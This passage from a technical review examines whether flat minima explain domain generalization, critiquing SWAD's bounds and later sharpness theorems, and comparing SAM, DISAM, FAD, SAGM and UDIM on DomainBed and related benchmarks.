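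Zhang and colleagues credit flatness as well as diversity. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the largest curvature is below 2/η, so a higher rate rules out the sharpest minima. This limit doesn't explain the low curvature they found for Lookahead, whose largest eigenvalue was 51, about half of SWAD's. At a rate of 0.0005 the limit is 4,000, far above even the 188 they measured for ERM, and it doesn't directly apply to Adam, which they used to train the fast weights. SAM had even lower curvature than Lookahead but was less accurate.

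### Work since 2025

Newer methods change what goes into the average. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) averages networks specialized in different source domains to stop any one domain from dominating. It does this within each training iteration instead of over a whole run. The paper does not use flatness to justify the method, and it lists difficulty in converging to flat minima among the method's weaknesses.

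*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that learns how to combine checkpoints from one run, whereas SWAD gives each checkpoint the same weight. The method is designed to recognize unfamiliar inputs, which is a different problem from classifying them correctly. The best results came from a range of checkpoints that began at the start of training, and using only late checkpoints was not consistently better. The gains were mixed on two of the network types tested.

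An alternative that needs less computation would be to choose a better single checkpoint instead of averaging. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 360 training runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, with 51 checkpoints each. The method picked the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities on source data from those within half a point of the best validation accuracy. The probabilities on unseen domains became slightly more reliable, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

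## Theorems that link flatness to error on shifted data

Cha and colleagues also supported SWAD, which averages the weights of one training run, with two theorems that bound a network's loss on an unseen domain using its training loss in a neighbourhood of its weights. For a real network, however, the bound is far above the largest possible loss, and flatness does not affect the term that depends on the shift. Later papers have tried to connect flatness and shift more closely, with some success in simplified networks.

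### SWAD's first theorem

Theorem 1 uses the highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights:

L_γ(w) = max L(w + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

This is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness at radius γ, so at a flat minimum L_γ(w) is barely higher than L(w). Suppose there are I source domains D₁, …, D_I with m training images in total, and the loss on any image lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − q over the choice of training images, the expected loss on the target domain T satisfies

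E_T(w) ≤ L_γ(w) + (1/2I) Σ Div(Dᵢ, T) + max_k √[(v_k ln(m/v_k) + ln(N/q)) / m]

The sum measures how far the target domain is from the source domains. Div(D, T) is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to any one set of images. It is 0 for identical domains and 2 for domains with no images in common.

The square root is a confidence term, which allows for the possibility that m images represent the source domains badly. It depends on N, the number of small regions it takes to cover every setting of the network's d weights:

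N = (diam/γ)^d, rounded up

Here diam is the largest distance between two settings. The confidence term also depends on v_k, the VC dimension of region k. This is the largest number of images that networks in that region can sort into two classes in every possible way. A larger γ reduces N but can only raise L_γ(w), so the bound is lowest for weights whose loss stays low over a wide area.

### The proof and the second theorem

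The proof takes four steps:

1. The loss never exceeds 1, so moving from the source domains to the target raises the expected loss by at most half the average divergence. This leaves only the expected loss on the source domains to bound.
2. Divide the weight settings into N regions so small that any two points in a region are within γ of each other. In the region that contains w, let w_k be the setting with the highest expected source loss. The expected loss at w can't be higher than at w_k.
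3. Standard VC theory limits how far the expected loss at w_k can exceed its training loss. The limit has to hold in all N regions at once, so the proof adds up the probabilities of failure in each. This step, called a union bound, puts ln N into the confidence term.
4. Because w_k is within γ of w, its training loss is at most L_γ(w).

Flatness appears only in the last step, where it limits the increase in the loss term. An ordinary VC bound contains the plain training loss L(w), which is never larger than L_γ(w). Theorem 1 uses L_γ(w) instead, which allows the VC dimension of a small region to replace that of the whole network but adds a ln N term. At a flat minimum, L_γ(w) is only a little larger than L(w), but flatness doesn't remove the ln N term.

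Theorem 2 concerns the weights ŵ that minimize L_γ. It compares their target loss with the lowest target loss that any weights could reach:

E_T(ŵ) − min E_T ≤ [min L_γ − min L] + (1/I) Σ Div(Dᵢ, T) + confidence terms

The difference in square brackets is the extra training loss from requiring a flat solution. It is small if the loss in some flat region is almost as low as anywhere else. The coefficient on the divergence is twice that in Theorem 1 because the proof moves between source and target twice, once for ŵ and once for the best weights on the target.

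SWAD doesn't minimize L_γ, so Theorem 2 applies to it only to the extent that averaging reaches a similar solution. SAM comes closer to minimizing L_γ but was less accurate than SWAD on DomainBed.

### How loose the bound is

On PACS, the DomainBed protocol leaves about 6,000 images for training. If the parameter space of a ResNet-50, with its 23 million weights, is only ten times wider than γ, N is 10 to the power of 23 million, and ln N is about 53 million. The covering part of the confidence term alone is then

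√(53,000,000 / 6,000) ≈ 94

although the loss cannot exceed 1. The version of the formula in the paper's appendix has 2m in place of m, which lowers the result to about 66. With m in the formula, it would take more than 53 million training images to bring this part below 1.

Choosing a larger γ doesn't solve the problem. With 6,000 images, the covering part falls below 1 only if the parameter space is less than 0.03% wider than γ. A perturbation of size γ could then reach almost any setting of the weights, and L_γ(w) would be close to the worst training loss the network can have.

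Cha and colleagues attribute the looseness to the union bound. This is reasonable, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the N regions as if each could fail independently, while networks in neighbouring regions are nearly identical and would mostly fail together. A better proof might therefore give a smaller confidence term, but Theorem 1 as it stands puts no useful limit on the error of a ResNet-50.

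A loose bound can still be informative if it ranks networks correctly. The divergence and the confidence term are the same for all networks with the same architecture, training data and γ, so the bound in Theorem 1 differs between such networks only through L_γ(w), the worst-case training loss. The theorem doesn't show that networks with lower L_γ(w) are better, so this has to be tested empirically. The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues also applies to L_γ(w).

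### Flatness and shift as separate terms

Ramé and colleagues objected that Theorem 1 adds a flatness term to a divergence term, and that flatness does not affect the divergence. A flatter minimum therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent. This objection would hold even if the bound were tight.

Suppose a flat network has L_γ = 0.1 and a sharp one has L_γ = 0.3, ignoring the confidence term. With no shift, their bounds are 0.1 and 0.3. If the source contains only photographs and the target only sketches, the domains share no images, so half the divergence is 1 and the bounds rise to 1.1 and 1.3. The flat network's bound is still lower by 0.2, but both bounds now exceed the maximum loss, so neither limits the target error. The domains in most DomainBed tasks are about this easy to tell apart.

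If the test landscape is modeled as displaced, by contrast, curvature multiplies the effect of the shift. Cha and colleagues' conjecture that flatness helps more under a shift relies on this multiplication. Their theorem only adds the effects of curvature and the shift, so it doesn't support the conjecture.

Ramé and colleagues also describe the divergence as a measure of diversity shift, because it compares only the inputs. If every image kept its probability but all the labels changed, the divergence would be 0, while the error could rise from 0 to 1. The inequality can therefore hold only if the relation between input and label stays the same, which excludes correlation shift. In their own analysis, they use bias and variance instead of flatness.

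Flatness and shift may still be related despite this objection, because an upper bound can leave out a relation that exists. To capture that relation, a theorem has to show how sensitivity to changes in the weights limits sensitivity to changes in the data.

### From sharpness to robustness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, made this connection for a simple kind of network. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells and call a network robust with constant ε if, within each cell, its loss on any example differs from its loss on a training example by at most ε. With n training examples and a largest possible loss of M, their bound is

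E_T(w) ≤ L(w) + M · dist + 2ε + 3M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/q)) / n]

Dist is the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the share of training examples and the share of target examples in each cell. If a shift rotates every handwritten digit by one degree and all the digits stay in their cells, dist is zero. The divergence in SWAD's theorem could be at its maximum for the same shift, because the training distribution may contain none of the rotated images.

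The second part of the argument bounds ε using a form of sharpness that takes the size of the weights into account:

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H)

A network with a single weight shows why this quantity also limits sensitivity to the input. Suppose the output is wx, the loss is ½(wx − y)², and the network fits the example perfectly. Changing the weight by δ raises the loss by ½x²δ², and changing the input by r raises it by ½w²r². The curvature is therefore x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. Multiplying the weight curvature by w² gives κ = w²x², so for inputs of a given size, κ is proportional to the input curvature.

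Zou and colleagues extend this to a network with one hidden layer of rectified units. The weights into the hidden layer stay at random values and only the output weights learn. For this network they prove, with a probability that depends on the number of inputs, that

ε ≤ ½r² · [c · κ + (4/3) · C · r]

Here r is an upper bound on the distance, in any cell, between the training example with the highest loss and a point where the loss is lowest. C is an upper bound on how quickly the input curvature changes within a cell. The factor c can be as large as n plus a remainder that shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider.

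In this bound, flatness helps against a shift because a flatter network can have larger cells for the same ε, and examples can shift further while staying in the same cell. This helps only when target examples fall in cells that also contain training examples. If all the sketches fall in cells with no photographs, dist reaches 2 and the bound is useless however flat the network is.

The confidence term doesn't depend on the number of weights, which is an improvement on SWAD's theorem. But it falls below the largest possible loss, M, only with more than 12 training examples per cell. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used K = 1,000 cells and n = 500 examples, for which the term is about 5M.

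That experiment used artificial data with a core feature and a misleading one, which agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. As the model grew, its error on the worst-affected group of examples stayed nearly constant. The confidence term of an older bound kept increasing, but that of the new bound did not. When the misleading feature's rate of agreement with the label was varied, the new bound followed the change in the data and was lower than the older one. These results show that the new bound is tighter, but not that flat networks rely less on misleading features.

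In another experiment, Zou and colleagues used ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights. They trained on 50 points, then rotated the true coefficients to generate shifted test data. Models with a larger λ had a smaller κ, and their test loss rose less. However, κ fell only because the weights were smaller. The trace of the Hessian in this model increases with λ, so the models whose test loss rose less were actually sharper by the ordinary average-case measure.

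The size of the weights is also enough to explain the result. Suppose the true coefficient changes from 1 to −1. On an input of 1, a model with weight 1 then has a squared error of 4, and a model with weight 0.5 has a squared error of 2.25. The second model's error is smaller because its prediction is closer to zero, and therefore closer to the new target of −1.

The evidence from neural networks comes from rotated handwritten digits. Zou and colleagues trained small networks with ERM, SWAD and two other methods, with six random seeds each, and held out one rotation angle at a time. Networks with lower κ tended to be more accurate on the held-out angle. This fits the theorem, but the held-out angles in the combined plot (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) lie between training angles, a much milder shift than one from photographs to sketches. Zou and colleagues also had to adjust the sharpness scale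 between methods before plotting them together.

### Weight changes as image changes

To explain why data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) makes networks more robust, Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, looked for a change in the input that has the same effect as a given change in the weights, rather than bounding input sensitivity by sharpness.

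In the single-weight network, changing the weight by Δ changes the output by xΔ, and changing the input by δ changes it by wδ. With x = 1 and w = 2, a weight change of 0.1 has the same effect as an input change of 0.05. For larger networks, Yoo and Yoon use the matrices of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and the inputs, called Jacobians. The singular values of a Jacobian measure how strongly it stretches changes in different directions. Their theorem finds a match for every input change up to size γ among the weight changes up to size

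γ · max over x of (σ_max of the input Jacobian / σ_min of the weight Jacobian)

A similar formula applies in the other direction. If the loss stays low over a large enough ball of weights, it also stays low for small changes to the images. The proof assumes that the outputs change linearly with small changes to weights and inputs, and that the Jacobians have full rank. Yoo and Yoon defend the linear approximation by citing results on very wide networks, whose weights barely move in training.

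The result is harder to apply because the matching weight change differs from image to image. A shift can alter each image differently, whereas ordinary sharpness applies one perturbation to the whole training set and averages the losses. A network could have low sharpness because no single perturbation raises the loss on many images at once, even though each image has some perturbation that raises its loss. Yoo and Yoon avoid this problem by considering perfectly fitted networks, which have zero loss on every image, and requiring that the loss at a flat minimum not rise at all within the radius. Networks in practice don't meet this condition exactly.

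Their second theorem shows that if an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, and the network fits all of them perfectly, then its minimum is flat within a corresponding radius in weight space. For the error on shifted data, they return to a bound like SWAD's, which includes a covering number and, as a separate term, half the divergence. Ramé and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to the final bound.

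The experiments compared five augmentations against a baseline trained without them. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the table gives the average loss under Gaussian noise on the weights (lower means flatter) and the error on corrupted images. The last two columns give the percentage accuracy of separately trained networks on unseen domains.

| Augmentation | What it does | Loss under weight noise | Corruption error | PACS | OfficeHome |
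|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | uses the standard training images | 2.37 | 59.1 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | blends several altered copies of an image | 1.87 | 42.6 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | applies random standard edits | 1.67 | 46.6 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | mixes other pictures into the image | 1.40 | 35.1 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAug | alters the image with another network | 2.38 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
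| StyleAug | changes the image's style | 3.39 | 70.9 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

Flatter networks did better on corrupted images, with only AugMix and RandAugment out of order. This pattern did not hold for domain shifts. StyleAug had the sharpest minimum on CIFAR-100 but the highest accuracy on PACS, where the domains differ mainly in style. PixMix had the flattest minimum but was slightly worse than ERM on PACS and 4.5 points worse on OfficeHome. This is not a direct test, because the flatness figures come from different networks than the PACS and OfficeHome accuracies. Yoo and Yoon report no flatness figures for those two datasets in the main comparison.

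The results on corruptions are easier to reconcile with the theorem, since noise and blur change an image less than redrawing it does. But the training images in this experiment varied along with flatness. Training on altered images can directly make a network less sensitive to such alterations, with a flatter minimum as a side effect. The flatness ranking also depends on the measure used. DeepAug had the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100 by a PAC-Bayesian measure, at 72 compared with 180 for ERM.

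### Weight changes as changes of distribution

In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) translated weight changes into changes of a whole probability distribution. They studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Mathematically, the network learns the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density p(x).

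The training target is therefore a property of the density, so changing the network's output has the same effect on the loss as changing the density in the opposite way. For example, data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 have the score −x. If a weight change adds 0.25x to the network's output, the loss is the same as if the network were unchanged and the target were −1.25x, which is the score of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.8.

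Lee and colleagues prove a general version for a network with a fixed random hidden layer and trainable output weights. A weight perturbation δ corresponds to the density

p̂(x) = e^(−I(x, δ)) p(x)

where I(x, δ) is a quadratic function of x. If p is Gaussian, p̂ is another Gaussian with a different mean and covariance. The quadratic form fits a hidden layer that responds linearly to its input, which is a considerable simplification. The equality also holds for the loss at a fixed x, so the new density changes the target score there without changing how often x occurs.

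A minimum that is flat out to radius Δ therefore keeps the same loss for every density p̂ that a perturbation up to Δ can produce. This guarantee covers only that family of distributions. The second theorem is meant to extend it to a general tolerance ℰ, the largest divergence from p at which the loss never rises, but it proves only that ℰ is at most the largest divergence within the family. Flatness thus raises the upper bound on ℰ without guaranteeing any particular tolerance, because a distribution outside the family could be closer to p and still raise the loss.

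The experiments measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. A lower FID means better images. The table gives the FID after 20 denoising steps, with the loss under weight noise on CIFAR-10 as the measure of flatness.

| Training | Loss under weight noise | CIFAR-10 | LSUN Tower | FFHQ faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.097 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 30.8 |
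| EMA | 0.099 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| SWA | 0.099 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| SAM | 0.063 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 31.9 |

Lee and colleagues report flatness for one of the three datasets, where only SAM made the minimum flatter. The two averaging methods, EMA and SWA, still improved image quality on all three. SAM was slightly better than averaging on CIFAR-10 but worse than standard training on the face images. Weight averaging can evidently help for reasons other than flatness, at least in diffusion models.

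SAM's flatter minimum did help in two other tests on CIFAR-10, though neither used data from a different source. In the first, rounding the weights from 32 to 8 bits raised the FID of the standard model from 34.5 to 48.0 and that of the EMA model from 10.6 to 20.7, while SAM's stayed at about 9. Rounding perturbs the weights, so this result mostly follows from the definition of flatness. The second test is closer to a distribution shift, because a diffusion model generating an image works on its own imperfect output instead of the real noisy images it saw in training. During generation, the size of the noise predicted by the SAM model differed from its training value by 3.3, compared with 11.4 for the standard model.

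### Gradual shifts and a convex counterexample

The links between flatness and robustness hold only for small changes, so a large shift might be easier to handle in small steps. In gradual domain adaptation, a network moves from source to target through a series of intermediate domains, labeling the new images itself at each one and retraining on those labels. Schapiro and Zhao, who compared SAM variants on shifted data, derived a sharpness-based bound for direct transfer to a new domain and another for gradual adaptation. The second bound is asymptotically no better than an earlier bound for self-training without SAM. Their experiments still showed gains from SAM, so they see a gap between the theory and SAM's performance.

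Even without distribution shift, low sharpness does not guarantee a low test loss. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) studies smooth convex losses, which have no separate basins and are usually the easiest case for theory. In some of its examples, a flat minimum of the training loss has a large expected loss on new data from the same distribution, while a sharp minimum generalizes as well as possible. An idealized version of SAM, which follows the gradient of the true worst-case loss, can converge quickly to such a flat minimum, and the practical version can end up at a sharp minimum that also generalizes poorly.

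A small example shows how a flat minimum can have a higher expected loss than a sharp one. Suppose half of all examples have loss max(0, −w)², which penalizes negative weights, and the other half have loss max(0, w)², which penalizes positive ones. If the training set contains only examples of the first kind, the training loss is zero for every w ≥ 0. Around w = 1, the training loss is constant up to a distance of 1, while at w = 0 it rises on one side. But the expected loss on new data is ½w², which is 0.5 at the flat minimum and 0 at the sharp one. With a single weight, a few more training examples would almost certainly correct this. But with 20 examples and ten million weights, where the examples are divided at random into the two kinds separately for each weight, about ten weights would still have only examples of the first kind.

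The convex constructions also limit how much a better proof could tighten SWAD's theorem. They involve no shift, so the divergence is zero, and the worst-case training loss is low near a flat minimum. The test loss is still high, so any valid bound of the same form must have a large confidence term for these problems, whether or not its proof uses a union bound. A tighter theorem would have to use some property of real networks or data that the convex problems lack.

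## Training objectives that measure flatness: SAM, FAD and DGSAM

SWAD finds flat minima indirectly, by averaging weights. Other methods include a measure of flatness in the training objective and optimize it directly. SAM, for example, minimizes worst-case sharpness. On DomainBed, unmodified SAM improves on ERM's average accuracy by less than a point. Versions designed for training data from several domains improve on it by about two to three points. SWAD gains about as much with less computation.

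### SAM without changes

In the DomainBed experiments of Cha and colleagues, SAM averaged 64.5%, only 0.3 points above their ERM rerun. It gained 1.6 points on PACS, 2.1 on VLCS, 2.0 on OfficeHome and 0.3 on DomainNet, but lost 4.5 on TerraIncognita, the wildlife camera dataset. Without TerraIncognita, the average gain would have been 1.5 points.

*Supplementary Materials to 'Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization'* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAM scores below ERM at all four locations, by between 1.6 and 8.0 points, so one difficult camera can't explain the loss.

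On TerraIncognita, SAM also did worse than ERM at the camera locations it had trained on. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, found that accuracy on held-out images from those locations fell from 93.6% with ERM to 88.9% with SAM. On the other four datasets, SAM raised this accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The problem on TerraIncognita therefore began in training, before any domain shift. SAM was below ERM at every perturbation size (ρ) they tried.

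Their explanation is that SAM's uphill step follows the gradient of the total loss, so the domain with the largest gradient dominates its direction. This is usually the domain the network has learned least well so far, and the perturbation interferes with it most. In their training curves on TerraIncognita, the source domains did drift further apart with SAM than with ERM.

Their remedy, domain-inspired SAM (DISAM), changes only the uphill direction. Each source domain's gradient gets the weight

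αᵢ − (2λ/M)(Lᵢ − L̄)

where αᵢ is the domain's share of the training examples, M is the number of domains, Lᵢ is the domain's current loss and L̄ is the average of these losses. With three equally large domains, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and the default λ of 0.1, the weights change from one third each to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. This costs about 0.01 seconds per step.

DISAM raised accuracy on TerraIncognita to 94.8% at the source locations and from SAM's 43.3% to 47.9% at unseen locations. Cha and colleagues' ERM rerun reached 47.8% at unseen locations, so on this dataset DISAM mostly recovered the accuracy that SAM had lost. The average over the five datasets rose from 64.5% to 66.4%, and TerraIncognita accounts for about half of that increase. Some of the rest may come from tuning, because the SAM figures are identical to Cha and colleagues', while the DISAM runs used hyperparameters from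 another method. But in a direct comparison on PACS and OfficeHome, DISAM was more accurate than SAM over a wide range of ρ and tolerated perturbations about twice as large.

SAM doesn't always do worse than ordinary training on TerraIncognita. In the runs described in the section on FAD, it scored 45.7% against 44.4%, a gap hardly larger than the standard errors. The dataset on which SAM does worse can also change with the pretrained network. Zhang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, using an existing method for domain generalization. Adding SAM raised accuracy on TerraIncognita from 59.7% to 60.0% but lowered it on DomainNet from 63.1% to 58.6%. DISAM avoided this loss too, scoring 63.6% on DomainNet.

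### Eight versions of SAM on small datasets

Schapiro and Zhao report a much larger gain. They compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, the optimizer that DomainBed uses for ERM. They trained small networks from random weights on one source domain and tested them on one target domain. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target.

| Dataset | Source domain | Target domain | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
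|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | handwritten digits | digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Color MNIST | handwritten digits | digits with 1 added to every pixel value | 85.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 |
| Covertype | forest plots close to water | forest plots far from water | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Portraits | oldest school photographs | most recent school photographs | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |

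According to Schapiro and Zhao, SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average. This is the mean of the relative gains, so an increase from 25.3% to 26.1% on Rotated MNIST counts as 3.3%. In percentage points, the mean gain is 3.4, and almost two thirds of it comes from Color MNIST. For their larger figure, 8.01% (5.4 percentage points), they chose the highest-scoring variant on each dataset after seeing the results.

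FisherSAM, which scales the perturbation by an estimate of how strongly each weight affects the predictions, scored highest on both digit datasets. FriendlySAM scored highest on the other two and was the best variant overall, with a mean gain of 5.1 points. It removes from the uphill direction the part that the batch shares with the whole training set, so the perturbation depends mostly on what is specific to the batch.

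The comparison has a serious flaw. The SAM runs used a learning rate of 0.01 and the Adam runs used 0.001, so some or all of the gain could come from the larger steps. In the Lookahead experiments on PACS, a tenfold increase in the learning rate changed ERM's accuracy on shifted data by more than seven points. SAM also used twice the computation.

Color MNIST is very different from the similarly named dataset in DomainBed. Its target images differ from the source images only by a constant, and the relation between image and label stays the same, so the large gain on it is not evidence of robustness to correlation shift. One variant, NoSAM, perturbs only the network's normalization layers and still reached 95.3%, more than SAM. Flatness in the other layers therefore seems to matter little for this shift.

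In a second experiment, the networks adapted gradually through unlabeled intermediate domains. With 50 intermediate rotations, Adam's accuracy on Rotated MNIST rose from 25.3% to 93.8%, and SAM reached 94.5%. SAM's mean gain over Adam across the four datasets was 0.7 points. Some SAM variants that need less compute did worse than Adam. On Rotated MNIST, LookSAM scored 89.6%, and K-SAM, which uses only the examples with the highest loss, scored 85.1%.

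### FAD: loss and slope

Flatness-aware minimization for domain generalization (FAD) penalizes the slope of the nearby loss as well as its height. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, combine two measures:

R₀(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w)

R₁(w) = ρ · max ‖∇L(w + δ)‖

Both maxima run over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. R₀ is the familiar worst-case sharpness, which they call zeroth-order flatness. R₁, first-order flatness, is the steepest slope in the neighbourhood times its radius. Despite the names, high values mean that the minimum is sharp. FAD minimizes

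L(w) + β[αR₀(w) + (1 − α)R₁(w)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty and α divides it between the two measures.

If the loss is an exact quadratic bowl around the minimum, the second measure adds no information, because R₁ = λρ² is always twice R₀ = ½λρ², where λ is the largest curvature. This ratio can change when the loss has a more complicated shape within the radius. For example, with ρ = 0.05, the smooth bowl L = 8w² and the rippled loss L = 0.01(1 − cos 200w) both have a zeroth-order flatness of 0.02 at w = 0. But the ripples are steep, so first-order flatness is 0.10 for the rippled loss and 0.04 for the bowl. The curvature at w = 0 is 400 for the rippled loss and 16 for the bowl.

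Computing the gradient of R₁ exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. FAD approximates them with differences between ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g₀ at w, climb a distance ρ along it, and compute g₁ there. The difference h₀ = g₁ − g₀ approximates the gradient of R₀.
2. Return to w, move a distance ρ along h₀, and compute g₂.
3. From that point, climb a further ρ along g₂ and compute g₃. The difference h₁ = g₃ − g₂ approximates the gradient of R₁.
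4. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η[g₀ + β(αh₀ + (1 − α)h₁)].

If α and β are both 1, the bracket reduces to g₁ and the method is SAM. Otherwise each step needs four gradients. Training for 5,000 iterations took 1,614 seconds with Adam, 3,326 with SAM and 5,058 with FAD. GAM, an earlier method that penalizes only first-order flatness, took 8,074 seconds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared these methods with the same pretrained ResNet-50 and selection rule, using only source data. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on unseen domains. AdaBelief is a variant of Adam with no flatness penalty.

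| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (ERM) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| AdaBelief | 84.6 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 63.9 |
| SAM | 85.3 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 45.7 | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| GAM | 86.1 | 78.5 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 64.4 |
| FAD | 88.2 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 65.3 |
| SWAD with Adam | 86.8 | 79.1 | 70.1 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 65.3 |

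FAD beats Adam by 2.0 points on average and SAM by 1.2. On a sixth dataset, NICO++, it scored 79.0%, compared with 76.9% for Adam and 77.9% for SAM. SAM's advantage over Adam is small, and switching from Adam to another ordinary optimizer gains nearly as much. SWAD has the same average as FAD but needs far less computation. FAD scores higher than SWAD on PACS but lower on VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Some of the Adam results may not come from a new run, since the figures for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome match those in Cha and colleagues' rerun.

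Training Adam for longer narrows FAD's lead. On PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++, FAD averaged 78.7% after 5,000 iterations and Adam 76.3%. With 15,000 iterations, which took slightly less time than FAD's 5,000, Adam reached 77.3%. The remaining 1.4-point gap comes mostly from PACS, where FAD was still 4.2 points ahead, while Adam was 0.4 points ahead on OfficeHome. Applying FAD's penalty in only some iterations reduces its training time. On PACS and NICO++, FAD beat SAM and GAM in less time when it used the penalty in 10% or 50% of iterations.

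To see whether the gains follow flatness, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the Hessian of networks trained on three PACS domains, with sketches held out. The last column below gives PACS accuracy averaged over all four domains, each held out in turn.

| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 137 | 1,513 | 79.9 |
| Adam | 131 | 1,382 | 84.2 |
| SAM | 1.8 | 7.6 | 85.3 |
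| GAM | 1.6 | 6.1 | 86.1 |
| FAD | 0.7 | 4.6 | 88.2 |

Among the three flatness methods, lower curvature goes with higher accuracy, but the sizes of the changes correspond less closely. SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 75 compared with Adam and gains 1.1 points of accuracy, while FAD lowers it by a further factor of 2.5 and gains another 2.9 points. SGD and Adam have almost the same curvature, but their accuracies differ by 4.3 points. If flatness drives the gains on PACS, something else affects accuracy at least as much.

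Zhang, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the target loss. As in SWAD's theorem, the bound has a separate term for the distance between source and target, which flatness doesn't affect. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

### SAGM: making two gradients agree

SAM takes its downhill step using only the gradient at the perturbed weights. If that gradient points in a different direction from the one at w, a step can lower the perturbed loss and raise the ordinary one. Sharpness-aware gradient matching (SAGM) tries to bring the two gradients into line. Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, write its objective as

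L(w) + L(w + ρ · g/‖g‖ − αg)

where g is the gradient at w. The first two parts of the second argument are SAM's perturbed weights, ŵ. The last part, −αg, moves them slightly back downhill. For a small α, the second loss is approximately

L(ŵ) − α · g · ĝ

where ĝ is the gradient at ŵ. The product g · ĝ is large when the two gradients point the same way, so minimizing the objective lowers both losses and rewards agreement between their gradients.

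The adjustment is small because Wang and colleagues set α to 0.001 or 0.0005, depending on the dataset. With a gradient of length 2 and α = 0.001, the weights climb 0.05 and move back 0.002. SAGM takes the same time per step as SAM, while GSAM, another variant meant to reduce the gap between the perturbed and ordinary loss, takes about 4% longer.

The next table collects DomainBed results for a ResNet-50 from Cha and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues followed the tuning procedure of Cha's group, and the DISAM runs used SAGM's settings, so the comparison is fairer than most. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the FAD table, where the ERM baseline is almost a point lower.

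| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| GSAM | 85.9 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 47.0 | 44.6 | 65.1 |
| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| SAM with DISAM | 87.3 | 80.1 | 70.7 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| SAGM with DISAM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 67.0 |

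SAGM beats SAM by 1.6 points on average, but about two thirds of that gain comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM had failed. On the other four datasets, the mean gain is 0.65 points. SAGM beats ERM on every dataset, by 1.9 points on average. Adding DISAM brings the average to 67.0%, about the same as SWAD's 66.9%.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and other renditions. On ordinary ImageNet images, SAGM scored 77.4% and SAM 76.9%. That advantage hardly carried over to the renditions, where SAGM scored 23.9% and SAM 23.8%.

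### Flatness on altered images

SAM, FAD and SAGM all measure flatness on the source data, so they can't detect a shift that raises the loss throughout a basin. Shin and colleagues try to deal with this case directly. Their method, unknown domain inconsistency minimization (UDIM), adds a second term to SAM's objective:

max over e and w′ of |L_e(w′) − L_s(w′)|

L_s is the loss on the source domain, and L_e is the loss on another domain e. The weights w′ range over the flat region around w, which contains all points within distance ρ where the source loss differs from its value at w by at most γ. The term is the largest difference between the two losses in that region.

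Suppose the source loss is 0.1 throughout the region, while the loss on another domain varies between 0.2 and 0.6. SAM has no sharpness left to reduce, because the source loss is already flat. UDIM's second term is 0.5, and moving to weights where the other domain's loss is lower can still reduce it.

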